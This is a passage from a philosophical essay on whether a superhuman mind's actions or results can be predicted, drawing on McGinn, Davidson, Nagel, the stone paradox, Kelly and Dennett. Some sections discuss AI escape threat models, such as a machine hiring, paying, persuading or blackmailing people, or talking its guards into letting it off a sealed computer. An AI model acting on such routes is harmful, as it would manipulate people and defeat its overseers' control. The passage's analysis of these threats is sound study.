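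Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry use a similar distinction against McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). People may be able to state and use an answer that never feels satisfying. McGinn's evidence is largely about satisfaction. He invites readers to imagine any observable property of the brain that would remove the sense of mystery, and predicts that they will fail. They may well fail, but many physicists find quantum theory baffling as a picture of the world and still use it every day to make accurate predictions.

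Writing, instruments and other people can also help a mind do more than it could alone. Cameras convert infrared light, which nobody can see, into visible colours. Students use ordinary algebra to calculate in ten-dimensional space, though nobody can picture it. A group can hold a theory that is too large for any one member. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks in one branch of algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages written by about a hundred mathematicians.

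Wolpert accepts that such tools have enormously extended the abilities we began with, but doubts that they have given us any wholly new kind of ability. However, he has no test for when an ability is new in kind. If algebra in ten dimensions is only an extension of an old ability, it is not clear what would count as a new one, or why we should expect a superhuman mind to have it.

### Could we recognise a wholly alien mind?

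Donald Davidson questioned whether the idea of a completely foreign way of thinking makes sense. A conceptual scheme, as philosophers use the term, is the system of concepts through which someone understands the world. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson associated a scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. Someone with a wholly different scheme would then speak a language that nobody could translate into ours.

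Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asks what evidence we could have that something we could not translate was a language. To treat someone's noises as speech, we have to suppose that the speaker means and believes something, and working out what they mean and believe is already the beginning of translation. If every attempt to translate the noises failed, we would have no more reason to think they were speech than to think they were just noise.

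Davidson added an argument about truth so that his case would not rest on defining a language as something we can translate. A scheme has to fit the world, which means that most of what its users believe has to be true. Davidson thought our best account of truth came from the logician Alfred Tarski. It requires a statement of this form for every sentence of a language: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German into our own language. Davidson argued that without a translation we cannot make sense of the claim that the foreign sentences are true, and so cannot make sense of a scheme that is mostly true and wholly untranslatable.

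Relying on an interpreter would not help. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian, and that a Saturnian tells us he can translate Plutonian, a language we cannot translate. We would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. We would have a similar doubt about an AI that told us, in excellent English, that it was having thoughts no human could follow.

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that this is a form of idealism, because it makes what exists depend on what we can think. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the thesis Nagel attacks: necessarily, if something exists, someone who counts as one of us could conceive that it exists. A person counts as one of us only if their mental capacities are not significantly superior or inferior to Nagel's own.

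Nagel asks us to imagine people who never pass a mental age of nine. They can talk and reason, but they will never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. Suppose they are the only people there are. One of them wonders whether there are truths none of them could ever grasp, and another replies, on Davidson's grounds, that the suggestion makes no sense. The first is plainly right, and Nagel thinks there could be beings who stand to us as we stand to these people.

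This seems decisive against the claim that everything real must be conceivable by us. It is less clear that it defeats Davidson, because the nine-year-olds share most of our concepts. We could talk to them about food, weather and one another, and they would have plenty of evidence that we were speaking a language. Nagel's example supports partial closure, while Davidson's argument is most convincing against a total failure of translation. (Davidson also argued against partial failure, on the grounds that we could never say whether the others differed from us in their concepts or only in their beliefs.)

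We could hardly call a mind superhuman if it were alien to us in every respect. We call a mind better than ours because it does better at things we can describe, such as winning games, curing diseases and building bridges. If we could not describe anything it did, we would have no grounds for calling it capable at all.

### Effects we could describe

Even if partial closure is real and a superhuman mind has some concepts we can never form, its effects would still occur in a world we can partly describe. Wolpert notes that other species, including many that we have wiped out, have been able to see the effects of human science perfectly well. The example is not reassuring, because an animal can notice that its forest is gone without having had any way to foresee the loss.

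Deutsch gave an example of how this can happen in his conversation with Harris. Suppose astronomers searching for extraterrestrial life keep a bottle of champagne to open if they find any. Whether the cork comes out depends far more on whether there is life on another planet than on temperature or gas pressure. An observer with no concept of extraterrestrial life could understand the description "the cork will come out" but could not work out what the event depended on.

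Such an observer could still learn something. After watching people at other celebrations, they might notice that corks come out when people cheer, and they could be sure that no cork would fly faster than light. Closure would deprive them of the explanation and most of their advance warning, but they could still find some regularities. The loss matters more if the effects they care about depend on the missing concept, but they cannot list the concepts they are missing.

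If Nagel's nine-year-olds had lived near the New Mexico laboratory where physicists built the first atomic bomb, they could have described the flash in the desert in July 1945 in their own words, but they could not have predicted it by watching the trucks and fences. If they had known the physicists were trying to win a war, however, they could have guessed that the enemy would soon be worse off.

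## The charge that a perfect, unknowable mind is a word game

McGinn, Wolpert and Nagel all give reasons for thinking that some truths lie beyond us. In everyday arguments about superhuman machines, people often give no such reasons and rely on the word "superhuman" alone. Critics compare such arguments to the old puzzles about an all-powerful God. Philosophers have examined those puzzles closely, so we can say fairly exactly what the fault is and check whether arguments about machines have the same fault.

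### The paradox of the stone

A being is *omnipotent* if it is all-powerful. The *omnipotence paradox* is the puzzle whether such a being can set itself a task it cannot do. In *An analysis of the stone paradox*, Schrader (1975) gives the usual version:

1. Either God can create a stone that God cannot lift, or God cannot create such a stone.
2. If God can create one, God is not omnipotent, because God cannot lift it.
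3. If God cannot create one, God is not omnipotent, because God cannot create it.
4. Therefore God is not omnipotent.

Schrader points out that the argument uses nothing peculiar to God. Any other name could replace "God" in it, so if the argument works, nothing could be omnipotent, including a machine.

Line 2 is weaker than it looks. Someone who could sell their only car can still drive today. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* explains that a being that could create the stone but never does may have no present limitation. The paradox is therefore a problem only for a being that is omnipotent at every moment and could not have been otherwise. The puzzle has lasted because theologians have traditionally described God that way.

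### Whether the task is a real one

Most replies attack line 3. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that an omnipotent being can do anything that involves no contradiction. No amount of skill would let someone draw a square circle, because the words "square circle" don't describe any drawing. In 1963 the philosopher George Mavrodes applied the same idea to the stone. If God is omnipotent, then a stone too heavy for God to lift is a stone too heavy for a being that can lift any stone. That is also a contradiction, so God can be omnipotent without being able to create one.

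An obvious objection is that Mavrodes assumes God is omnipotent, which is the point in dispute. Brown and Nagasawa (2005), in *Anything You Can Do, God Can Do Better*, accept the objection but argue that the paradox also assumes its own conclusion, that God is not omnipotent. Being unable to do something counts against omnipotence only if the thing is possible. An omnipotent being can lift every stone that it is possible to lift, so a stone God cannot lift is possible only if God is not omnipotent. Anyone who asserts line 3 has therefore assumed line 4.

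But people often make things they can't lift. Grim (2006), in *Impossibility Arguments*, observes that he could make a mass of concrete too heavy for him to lift, so the task can't be contradictory. He also reports an example from J. L. Cowan in which each trainee on a survival course has to build a boat that can carry them on water and that they can carry on land. Smith and Brown manage it and Jones doesn't, so surely they have done something Jones could not.

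Brown and Nagasawa answer that one description can cover different tasks. In their example, Lisa can hold her own child in her arms and Nick can't hold his, but Lisa's child is one year old and Nick's is forty-seven. Nick's inability to hold his child therefore doesn't show that his arms are weak.

Wade Savage took another route in 1967. He restated the paradox for any being $x$, so that no one could escape it by defining God as omnipotent. As Schrader reports, he then argued that "$x$ cannot create a stone that $x$ cannot lift" is logically the same as "$x$ can lift any stone that $x$ can create":

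$$\neg\exists y\,(Sy \wedge Cxy \wedge \neg Lxy) \;\equiv\; \forall y\,((Sy \wedge Cxy) \rightarrow Lxy)$$

Here $Sy$ means that $y$ is a stone, $Cxy$ that $x$ can create $y$, and $Lxy$ that $x$ can lift $y$. The right-hand side doesn't sound like a limitation.

Schrader objects that rewording a limitation does not remove it. "I cannot make paper aeroplanes" is equivalent to "nothing I can make is a paper aeroplane", and both describe the same inability. He is right, but this doesn't justify line 3. The formula is true of a being that can create only pebbles and lift only bricks, and also of a being that can create and lift stones of any weight. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply that $x$ is limited.

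This suggests another reading of Grim's example of the concrete block. A man who can cast a 200-kilogram block but lift only 50 kilograms can make something he can't lift because he can cast more than he can lift. The "ability" that an omnipotent being lacks is a gap between what it can make and what it can lift.

### Doing the impossible, or having the most power

Frankfurt (1998), in *The Logic of Omnipotence*, first published in 1964, complains that Mavrodes offers almost no support for the principle that an omnipotent being need not do what is self-contradictory, only references showing that Aquinas accepted it too. René Descartes rejected the principle and held that God could have made it false that twice four is eight. Frankfurt argues that if we drop the principle, a being able to do the impossible could create a stone it cannot lift and then lift it.

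This answer is neat, but few philosophers adopt it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one reason. If God could make twice four equal nine, then possibly God does so. Necessarily, if God does so, then twice four equals nine. It follows that twice four could equal nine, which almost nobody accepts.

A more general problem is that, in standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a being both can and cannot lift the stone. Since it can lift the stone, the statement "it can lift the stone or the Moon is made of cheese" is true. But it cannot lift the stone, so the Moon must be made of cheese. The same steps prove that the Moon is not made of cheese. Someone who describes a being this way can no longer tell us anything about it, because every statement about it follows, and so does its opposite.

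A more modest option is to define omnipotence by comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* calls it maximal power, meaning that no being could have more power overall. A maximally powerful being need not be able to do everything, or even everything that some weaker being can do. Brown and Nagasawa mention in a note that Hulk Hogan, the wrestler, can write an autobiography of Hulk Hogan, which God perhaps cannot, but that would hardly make Hogan more powerful overall.

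Narrower definitions also have problems. Under one, a being is omnipotent if it can do whatever it is possible for that being to do. Philosophers object with the example of McEar, an imaginary creature that by its nature can do nothing but scratch its ear. McEar can do everything it is possible for McEar to do, so it would count as omnipotent. Grim takes such failures to show that omnipotence in the full sense is impossible and that philosophers are now deciding how much less to settle for. He adds that a believer can always escape these arguments by leaving the word "God" vague, but that this gives up some of the belief's content.

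### Conclusions drawn from the word alone

We learn little about a being from the claim that it "can do anything" until someone says what "anything" covers, because people can interpret the word however they like. In the stone paradox, they take it to include two conflicting abilities, making an unliftable stone and lifting every stone.

The puzzle disappears for a merely superhuman mind. Stockfish could give away its pieces until it reached a position that it couldn't win. Nobody finds this paradoxical, because nobody claims that Stockfish can win from every position.

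Yet people who say that we can predict nothing about a superhuman mind, or that it would get round any obstacle, often give no reason except that it is beyond us. We can test such an argument by keeping the premise, reversing the conclusion and seeing whether the argument gets any worse. "It is so far beyond us that it would sweep us aside" is no better or worse than "it is so far beyond us that it would not bother to harm us." Our club player, by contrast, might say, "Stockfish is rated 1,800 points above me, so I will lose." Changing "lose" to "win" makes this argument absurd, because the rating gap is evidence that the player will lose.

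In *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, Barta (2023) is more careful than most, replacing each "omni-" in the traditional description of God with "optimally", so that a godlike machine is as capable, knowledgeable and good as the laws of physics allow. He argues that a machine probably can't reach all three limits at once. Engineers usually find that beyond some point they can improve one quality of a design only by giving up some of another, and he sees no reason why a machine's power and goodness should be an exception.

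This is a real argument with a stated premise, but it has little bearing on a machine that only has to be better than us. A car can be both faster and safer than a horse without being the fastest or safest vehicle physics allows.

### Kelly's attack on the ladder of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the idea of superhuman AI has become a religious one. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) disputes the inference from "more intelligent" to "able to overcome anything". He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity, like loudness, that can be turned up indefinitely. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but they are much worse than us at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

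"Meaningless" goes too far, because we can say that one mind is better than another in every domain without having a single scale of intelligence. Suppose mind A scores 9 at mathematics and 2 at cooking, while mind B scores 5 at both. If the two skills count equally, A is ahead by an average of 5.5 to 5. If cooking counts double, B is ahead by 5 to about 4.3. In this case, Kelly is right that the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. But if A scores higher than B at every skill, A is ahead whatever positive weights we choose. If A is better at nearly every skill, it is still ahead unless the exceptions carry a lot of weight.

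Kelly also predicts that no such mind will exist. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of artificial minds, because a design that does everything requires compromises that a specialist can avoid. This forecast is meaningful, but it is about engineering, so future machines could prove it wrong.

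Kelly also argues that intelligence is probably finite because, as far as science knows, no physical quantity is infinite. He asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at the limit. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly, grants that no agent could solve every problem or be the best at everything, but argues that a machine could be dangerous without doing either. It might be enough for the machine to easily solve a fairly short list of problems that are impossible for us, if they were the right problems.

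The same post offers evidence that the limit is not us. Human heads have to fit through birth canals, brains use a lot of energy and have to get rid of heat, and our neurons couldn't be much smaller without starting to fire at random. These constraints have little to do with thinking itself, and computers have different ones. Chess is an even simpler answer to Kelly's question. Machines already play it better than any human, so we are not the limit there, or in any other task where a machine outperforms everyone.

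Kelly's objection to "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress, is harder to dismiss. Cells take time to grow, and experiments on them take months or years. Without a particle collider, he says, physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about particles. We can therefore predict, for any mind, that if an answer depends on facts nobody has observed or can work out from existing evidence, someone has to make new observations. But we can't predict from this how much a better mind could work out from the evidence we already have, and the argument hardly applies to mathematics.

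Kelly ends by admitting he could be wrong. He puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero, which suggests that he doesn't think the idea is meaningless.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, develops Kelly's point about scales. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any overall score depends on how someone chose to weigh them. One formula might give a system 3.56, and an equally reasonable formula might give it a very different score.

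The paper calls a pattern of strengths and weaknesses like our own "familiar intelligence". It calls AI "strange intelligence", because a system can combine insights beyond any human with mistakes that hardly any human would make. An image classifier might recognise objects in a wide range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Nobody takes optical illusions as proof that people are unintelligent, yet someone who thinks of intelligence as a ladder will conclude from the classifier's mistake that it is far below us.

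This makes some forecasts less safe. We usually predict people by assuming that their abilities come in familiar bundles, so we expect someone who can prove a difficult theorem to be able to count the chairs in a room. With a strange mind, we can't infer from its theorems or its silly mistakes whether it would find a way out of a locked room. We have to test the abilities that matter, preferably one at a time. Stockfish is an extremely strange mind, but our club player can still predict the result of a chess game because the rating also comes from chess games.

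### Cats and emus

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a related attack in a talk about superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* summarises his arguments and answers them in turn.

He complains that people argue from A to B and then from B to C while changing what "B" means. For example, someone might call a machine superintelligent because it beats us on every test, and then say that a superintelligence can do whatever it wants. MIRI agrees that a lot of poor writing about the future does this, but doesn't know of any case where Bostrom does. It also argues that the case for concern doesn't depend on the word "superintelligence". Whatever makes humans better than mice at building submarines also makes us better at building particle accelerators and developing drugs, though our ancestors did none of those things. So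 some abilities are general, and a machine could have more of them than we do.

Cegłowski also gave examples of intelligent people failing to control less intelligent animals. Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat, but he was not especially good at predicting what one would do and could not have made it do much. Einstein could probably have got a cat into a carrier, but by physical force rather than intelligence. In the 1930s the Australian military tried to kill large numbers of emus, and the emus outmanoeuvred them.

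MIRI replies that a machine with an internet connection could hire somebody to deal with the cat. It adds that people are easier to influence than cats, because you can persuade, pay or blackmail a person using only text. In repeated encounters, such as those with the emus, the side that learns has the advantage. For example, people once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

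The examples do refute the claim that the more intelligent side always gets its way, since there are still plenty of rats. MIRI's answers don't show otherwise, but they don't depend on that claim. They rely on particular means, such as money, persuasion and time to learn, and we can ask whether a given machine would have them. If it has no money and can't contact anyone, it can't hire a cat-catcher. This is a better argument than "it would find a way", because somebody could show that it is wrong.

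### Replacing "perfect" with a stated standard

If the word "perfect" is the problem, we can ask what the mind is perfect at and who or what it faces. The answer often lets us state in advance a limit on what the mind can do. At noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player can't do better than draw against a careful human.

A perfect chess player would always choose a move that keeps the best result it can force, but that doesn't help if every move loses. Computers have worked out the result, with best play on both sides, for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and many of those positions are lost for one side. Suppose a perfect player has only a king, and our club player has a king and a queen and is to move. Except in unusual positions where the queen is immediately lost, the club player can force checkmate in at most ten moves, using a technique found in beginners' books.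 A perfect player can still save many lost positions by setting problems that a weaker opponent gets wrong, since its defeat is guaranteed only if the opponent plays correctly.

The Rubik's cube has no opponent, so the limit is cleaner. Anyone can prove part of it by counting. There are six faces, and you can turn each one a quarter-turn either way or a half-turn, which gives 18 possible turns. After the first turn only 15 are worth considering, because turning the same face again merely replaces one turn with another. The number of different sequences of between 1 and 16 turns is therefore at most

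$$18\left(1 + 15 + 15^2 + \dots + 15^{15}\right) \approx 8.4 \times 10^{18}$$

A Rubik's Cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions, and more than four in five of them need at least 17 turns to solve. Every position can be solved in 20 turns or fewer, and some cannot be solved in 19. Proving this took a great deal of computer time. For a position that needs 20 turns, a superhuman mind could find a solution faster than we can, but it could not find a shorter one.

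The proof is about the cube, so we do not need to understand how the mind thinks. We do need to assume that it only turns faces. Someone who says that a superhuman mind "would find a way" might mean that it would take the cube apart. That is a fair point, and the proof supports it by listing the assumptions that would have to fail.

### Chaos and the pinball player

AI Impacts gives two reasons why a superhuman mind might have little room to outperform us. A task, such as noughts and crosses, may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Or a task may be so hard that every mind soon reaches the same low limit on performance. Predicting a chaotic system is an example, because small uncertainties grow exponentially.

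Weather forecasts are an example. According to AI Impacts, large simulations of the atmosphere are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and time of year. The ten-day limit applies to existing simulations, and a better forecaster with better instruments might predict further ahead.

AI Impacts also uses pinball as an example, and some invented round numbers show why improvement is so slow. Suppose our uncertainty about the ball's position grows tenfold at each bounce, and the forecast is useless once the uncertainty reaches a centimetre. If the initial uncertainty is $\delta$ and the useless level is $L$, the forecast lasts for

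$$n = \log_{10}\frac{L}{\delta}$$

bounces. A measurement to within a thousandth of a millimetre gives four bounces. A measurement to within the width of an atom, which is ten thousand times better, gives eight. Each extra bounce costs another factor of ten in precision, and quantum mechanics eventually prevents any further improvement. Being cleverer doesn't help much with that.

Averages may still be predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but July will probably be warmer than January. AI Impacts accepts that a superhuman mind might find patterns of this kind that we have missed. It adds that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

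A commenter on the AI Impacts article objects that an agent doesn't have to predict a system to control it. An expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can reach it and avoids the chaotic parts of the table. People deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by building roofs. Another commenter argues that chaos even helps an agent that knows the state of the system well enough, since a tiny push now can produce a large change later.

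That is true in principle, but as others in the same discussion reply, the agent has to keep pushing, because the system soon drifts off course if the agent loses contact with it. Anyone else watching closely can also cancel out small pushes with their own corrections, and may need much less intelligence to do it.

AI Impacts suggests that chaos in the human brain might make people harder for a superhuman mind to manipulate. This is plausible if the manipulation requires precise control over a long period with no further contact. Otherwise chaos offers little protection, because people manipulate one another every day without predicting each other's thoughts. Chaos therefore limits what a mind can forecast much more than what it can bring about, as long as it can keep acting. It also limits our forecasts of that mind less than we might expect. For example, we can't predict a ball's tenth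 bounce, but we can expect that an expert will probably keep it in play longer than a beginner.

### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Many supposed limits on what any mind can do are conjectures, which are easy to mistake for proved limits such as the 20-turn limit for the Rubik's Cube.

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was among the best known. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each mention at most three of them. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition. There are $2^n$ possible assignments, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 variables. Some methods were faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis held that every method's worst-case time must grow exponentially with $n$. Researchers relied on it for years to argue that many other problems were hard too.

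In October 2026, a model from the AI company OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Another AI company, Anthropic, published its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. One of Anthropic's models had found the core algorithm. The $o(n)$ in the running time stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. Anyone who had written a year earlier that no mind, however intelligent, could solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time would have been wrong.

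The hypothesis was a reasonable guess, since many able people had looked for such a method without finding one. But their failure was mainly evidence about what human researchers could find, and that kind of evidence is weakest for judging what a better mind could find.

The same caution applies to the remark in MIRI's reply to Cegłowski that all the computing power in the universe would not be enough to brute-force a 2048-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption method. This is true, but factoring a large number would also crack the key, and nobody has proved that an ordinary computer can't do that quickly. Mathematicians already know how to do it quickly on a large enough quantum computer.

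Some codes do have a proved limit on what any mind can learn from the coded message. Suppose I shift each letter of a four-letter message along the alphabet by a random amount, use each shift only once, and then destroy the list of shifts. The message comes out as QXJT. One list of shifts would produce this from STOP and another from FIRE, and both lists were equally likely. The coded message therefore can't help any mind choose between the two, though a superhuman mind could still learn the message by asking me.

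### Which appeals to unknowability survive

The word-game charge defeats any argument whose only premise is that the mind is beyond us. It also defeats the claim that we can state no limit for such a mind, since we have just stated several. But it doesn't apply to Yampolskiy's proof that nobody could predict all of a smarter agent's decisions, which assumes only a mind better than ours, or to McGinn's argument about consciousness, which may be wrong but depends on premises about how we form concepts.

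Whether "it would find a way" is a word game depends on the reasons given for it. If someone says that a machine on a sealed computer would get out because it is superintelligent, and gives no other reason, the critics are right. If they say that it would get out because it can talk to its guards, and guards can sometimes be persuaded, they have made a claim about guards, which we can investigate.

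They might instead say that security experts have often declared a system sealed and then discovered a route that none of them had thought of. This argument appeals to the unknown, because it doesn't name the route, but it rests on a record of past mistakes. That record is a good reason to be less confident in the seal, though not to be certain that it will fail. Calling the argument a word game doesn't answer it, though a proof that covers every route would.

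The fact that no machine will be a god does little to support Kelly's conclusion that the danger is remote. A machine could lose every chess endgame that is already lost, need 20 turns to solve some Rubik's Cubes and fail to forecast next month's weather, and still be much better than us at everything we would need to do to stop it.

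## The case for predicting results without predicting actions

In Finney's 1998 comparison, insects cope with people without understanding them. Finney adds that insects probably don't understand anything, so he asks instead whether an insect's simple model of the world predicts people in the model's own terms. A butterfly has no concept of a collector, but its model includes large animals that might be dangerous, and flying away from those is the right response to a person with a net.

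Unlike butterflies, people can work out what an unfamiliar agent is trying to do and base a forecast on that.

### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) compares three ways to predict a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, you trace the electrical signals through the machine. This would work in principle but is hopelessly laborious, though it is the right stance for predicting that an unplugged computer won't move. From the *design stance*, you follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the *intentional stance*, you treat the machine as a rational agent that wants to win and has information about the position, and you expect it to make the most reasonable move. Dennett adds that the forecast is the same whether you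 call this information "beliefs" or "stored data".

Dennett acknowledges that forecasts made from the intentional stance can fail because the predictor is wrong about the machine's goals or information, because the machine's design has a flaw, or because the predictor is worse than the machine at finding the best move. The club player has this last problem when predicting Stockfish's moves. The intentional stance is therefore weakest at predicting the moves of superhuman opponents, which are the ones the sceptic has in mind.

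Assuming that a chess player wants to win can still shorten the list of moves they might make. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimates that a typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. Against a much stronger player, however, a club player's half-dozen may not include the move the opponent plays.

The intentional stance works better for less specific forecasts. You can't predict which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use, but you may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. Dennett sees this lack of detail as a strength, because it lets us chain forecasts together. He imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this had ever happened, but we can predict that the president would consult the cabinet and suspend him, and that reporters would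 cover the news conference. We can also predict that people would write letters to the editor about the resulting editorials, though nobody could predict a sentence of those letters.

Dennett also imagines a forecasting contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same forecast only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles away. The Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

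The Earthling can ignore details such as road closures because the driver will correct for them by taking another road. A thermostat is a simpler example. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict tomorrow's room temperature without knowing the weather or when the heating will come on. The heating comes on whenever the room gets too cold, so the weather affects when it runs but not how warm the room is.

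Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences). A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. Because you know where your friend is taking you, you are confident that you will arrive, even though you can't predict a single turn. You would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of the city. Most shortcuts in prediction also let you predict the intermediate steps. If someone turns over a coin every minute, starting from heads, you know without imagining each step that it will show heads after 100 minutes, and you can use the same rule to predict what it will show after 37.

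### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment about Deep Blue to explain Vingean uncertainty, in which we are unsure of a stronger agent's next action but confident of the result. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. You might give 40% to recapturing a piece and 2% to sacrificing the queen. Another player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to your probabilities. In the same position, it would recapture 40% of the time and sacrifice its queen 2% of the time.

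By construction, your forecast for the next move is the same whichever of the two you are playing. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue has no knowledge of chess beyond yours, and it uses your knowledge badly. You would always play the move you thought best, whereas RandomBlue plays it only some of the time. If it has a 2% chance on each turn of making a move that really is a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 40 moves is

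$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

You can't work out who will win just from being unsure of an opponent's moves. You can't predict the moves of either RandomBlue or Deep Blue, but RandomBlue's are random, while Deep Blue's depend on things in the position that you miss.

Read the Sequences makes the same point about two human players, the former world champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player who tried to guess either man's next move would look for the best move and give the same answer for both. The weak player can still believe that Kasparov is better, which means expecting the game to end in one of the many positions that are wins for Kasparov. A win for Mr G would count against that belief.

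### What a surprising move tells you

Suppose you think there is a 2% chance that a queen sacrifice wins through some combination you can't see, and a 98% chance that it loses the queen for nothing. You assume that Deep Blue will play the sacrifice if it wins and not otherwise, so you give the move a probability of 2%. RandomBlue will therefore play it 2% of the time, whether or not the sacrifice wins.

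Then your opponent sacrifices its queen. Against Deep Blue, you should be almost certain that the sacrifice wins, and you should expect to lose even sooner than you thought. The sacrifice still has a 2% chance of winning if you are playing RandomBlue, so you should take the queen.

Arbital gives the general reason. Deep Blue estimates each move's chance of winning and plays the move with the highest estimate. If it plays $z$, then for every other legal move $y$,

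$$EU(z) > EU(y)$$

where $EU$ is Deep Blue's estimate. Perhaps the move you expected was worse than you thought. But $z$ also had to beat all the others, so the likeliest explanation for a very surprising move is that it is much better than it looked.

This inference depends on the opponent rarely blundering. Suppose the opponent always plays the sacrifice when it wins, and also plays it with probability $\varepsilon$ when it loses. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sacrifice you have just seen wins is

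$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98\,\varepsilon}$$

This is about 95% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, but only about 50% if $\varepsilon$ is one in fifty, as it might be for another club player. The same move is therefore much stronger evidence from some opponents than from others.

How much you learn from Deep Blue's move also depends on your own limits. The rules of chess already settle whether the sacrifice wins. Someone who could work out every consequence of the rules would already know the answer and learn nothing about the position from Deep Blue's choice. If Anyone Builds It explains that a surprising move from a stronger player reveals a consequence of the rules that you had not worked out, even though you knew the rules.

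An observer with unlimited reasoning power could not hold different forecasts for the two games either. The probability of a whole sequence of moves is the product of the probabilities of the individual moves, each given the moves before it:

$$P(m_1, \dots, m_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(m_i \mid m_1, \dots, m_{i-1})$$

If Deep Blue and RandomBlue have the same move probabilities in every position, and you reply to both in the same way, then each possible game is as likely against one as against the other, and so is each result.

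Strictly speaking, your beliefs are inconsistent. If you multiplied out your forecasts for all of Deep Blue's moves, they would imply that it plays like RandomBlue and loses. But nobody can do this multiplication, because it would cover every position that could arise. It makes sense to go by Deep Blue's past results, which are much better evidence about who will win than your guesses about its moves.

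In noughts and crosses, people can easily work through all the consequences of a move. They can see that a perfect player's move was good without relying on the player's reputation, and the gap between predicting results and predicting actions mostly disappears.

### How much each forecast leaves open

We can measure the uncertainty that a forecast leaves in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, the uncertainty is

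$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In chess, White has 20 legal first moves. If you give each a probability of 5%, your uncertainty about the move is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. If Dennett's stance narrows the list to six equally likely moves, 2.6 bits remain. A forecast that the stronger player has a 99% chance of winning leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it will win. That is about one fiftieth of the original 4.3 bits, although the game may not end for another 60 moves.

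An 800-point lead in Elo rating gives an expected score of 0.99, counting a draw as half a point. The stronger player's chance of winning is therefore between 98% and 99%. It is about 98% if the player never loses and draws the other 2% of games, and 99% if it never draws. At 98%, the uncertainty about whether it wins is 0.14 bits. The weaker player has at most a 1% chance of winning.

Bits measure how much a forecast leaves open, not whether it answers your question. The forecast of the result is excellent for someone betting on the game, but almost useless for someone deciding which side of the board to defend on the next move.

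### A parallel with share prices

People already can't outguess the stock market. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* uses the market as an analogy to define two kinds of efficiency, both relative to a particular observer.

An agent is *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you can't tell in advance which way its estimates are wrong. Share prices in large, busy markets are an example. They can be badly wrong, and they sometimes crash, but someone who claims to reliably predict 10% monthly changes in the share prices of the largest US companies is almost certainly mistaken. If a simple method worked, traders would use it until prices adjusted and it stopped working.

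An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one you can think of. You can therefore reject any prediction that it will overlook a better option that is obvious to you. Suppose somebody predicts that a machine built to make paperclips will follow plan X, and you think plan Y would make more paperclips. If the machine is efficient, it won't follow X, unless Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks. You still can't predict that it will follow Y, because it may have thought of something better than either.

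Efficiency is a strong assumption. Arbital says that no known agent is instrumentally efficient relative to humans outside very narrow domains. Even chess engines sometimes play moves that a grandmaster with hours to think might improve on. But an ordinary player should treat an engine as efficient and assume that any apparent mistake is their own misunderstanding.

Companies don't meet this standard. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake. The mistake persisted because those investors had no way to profit by correcting it themselves.

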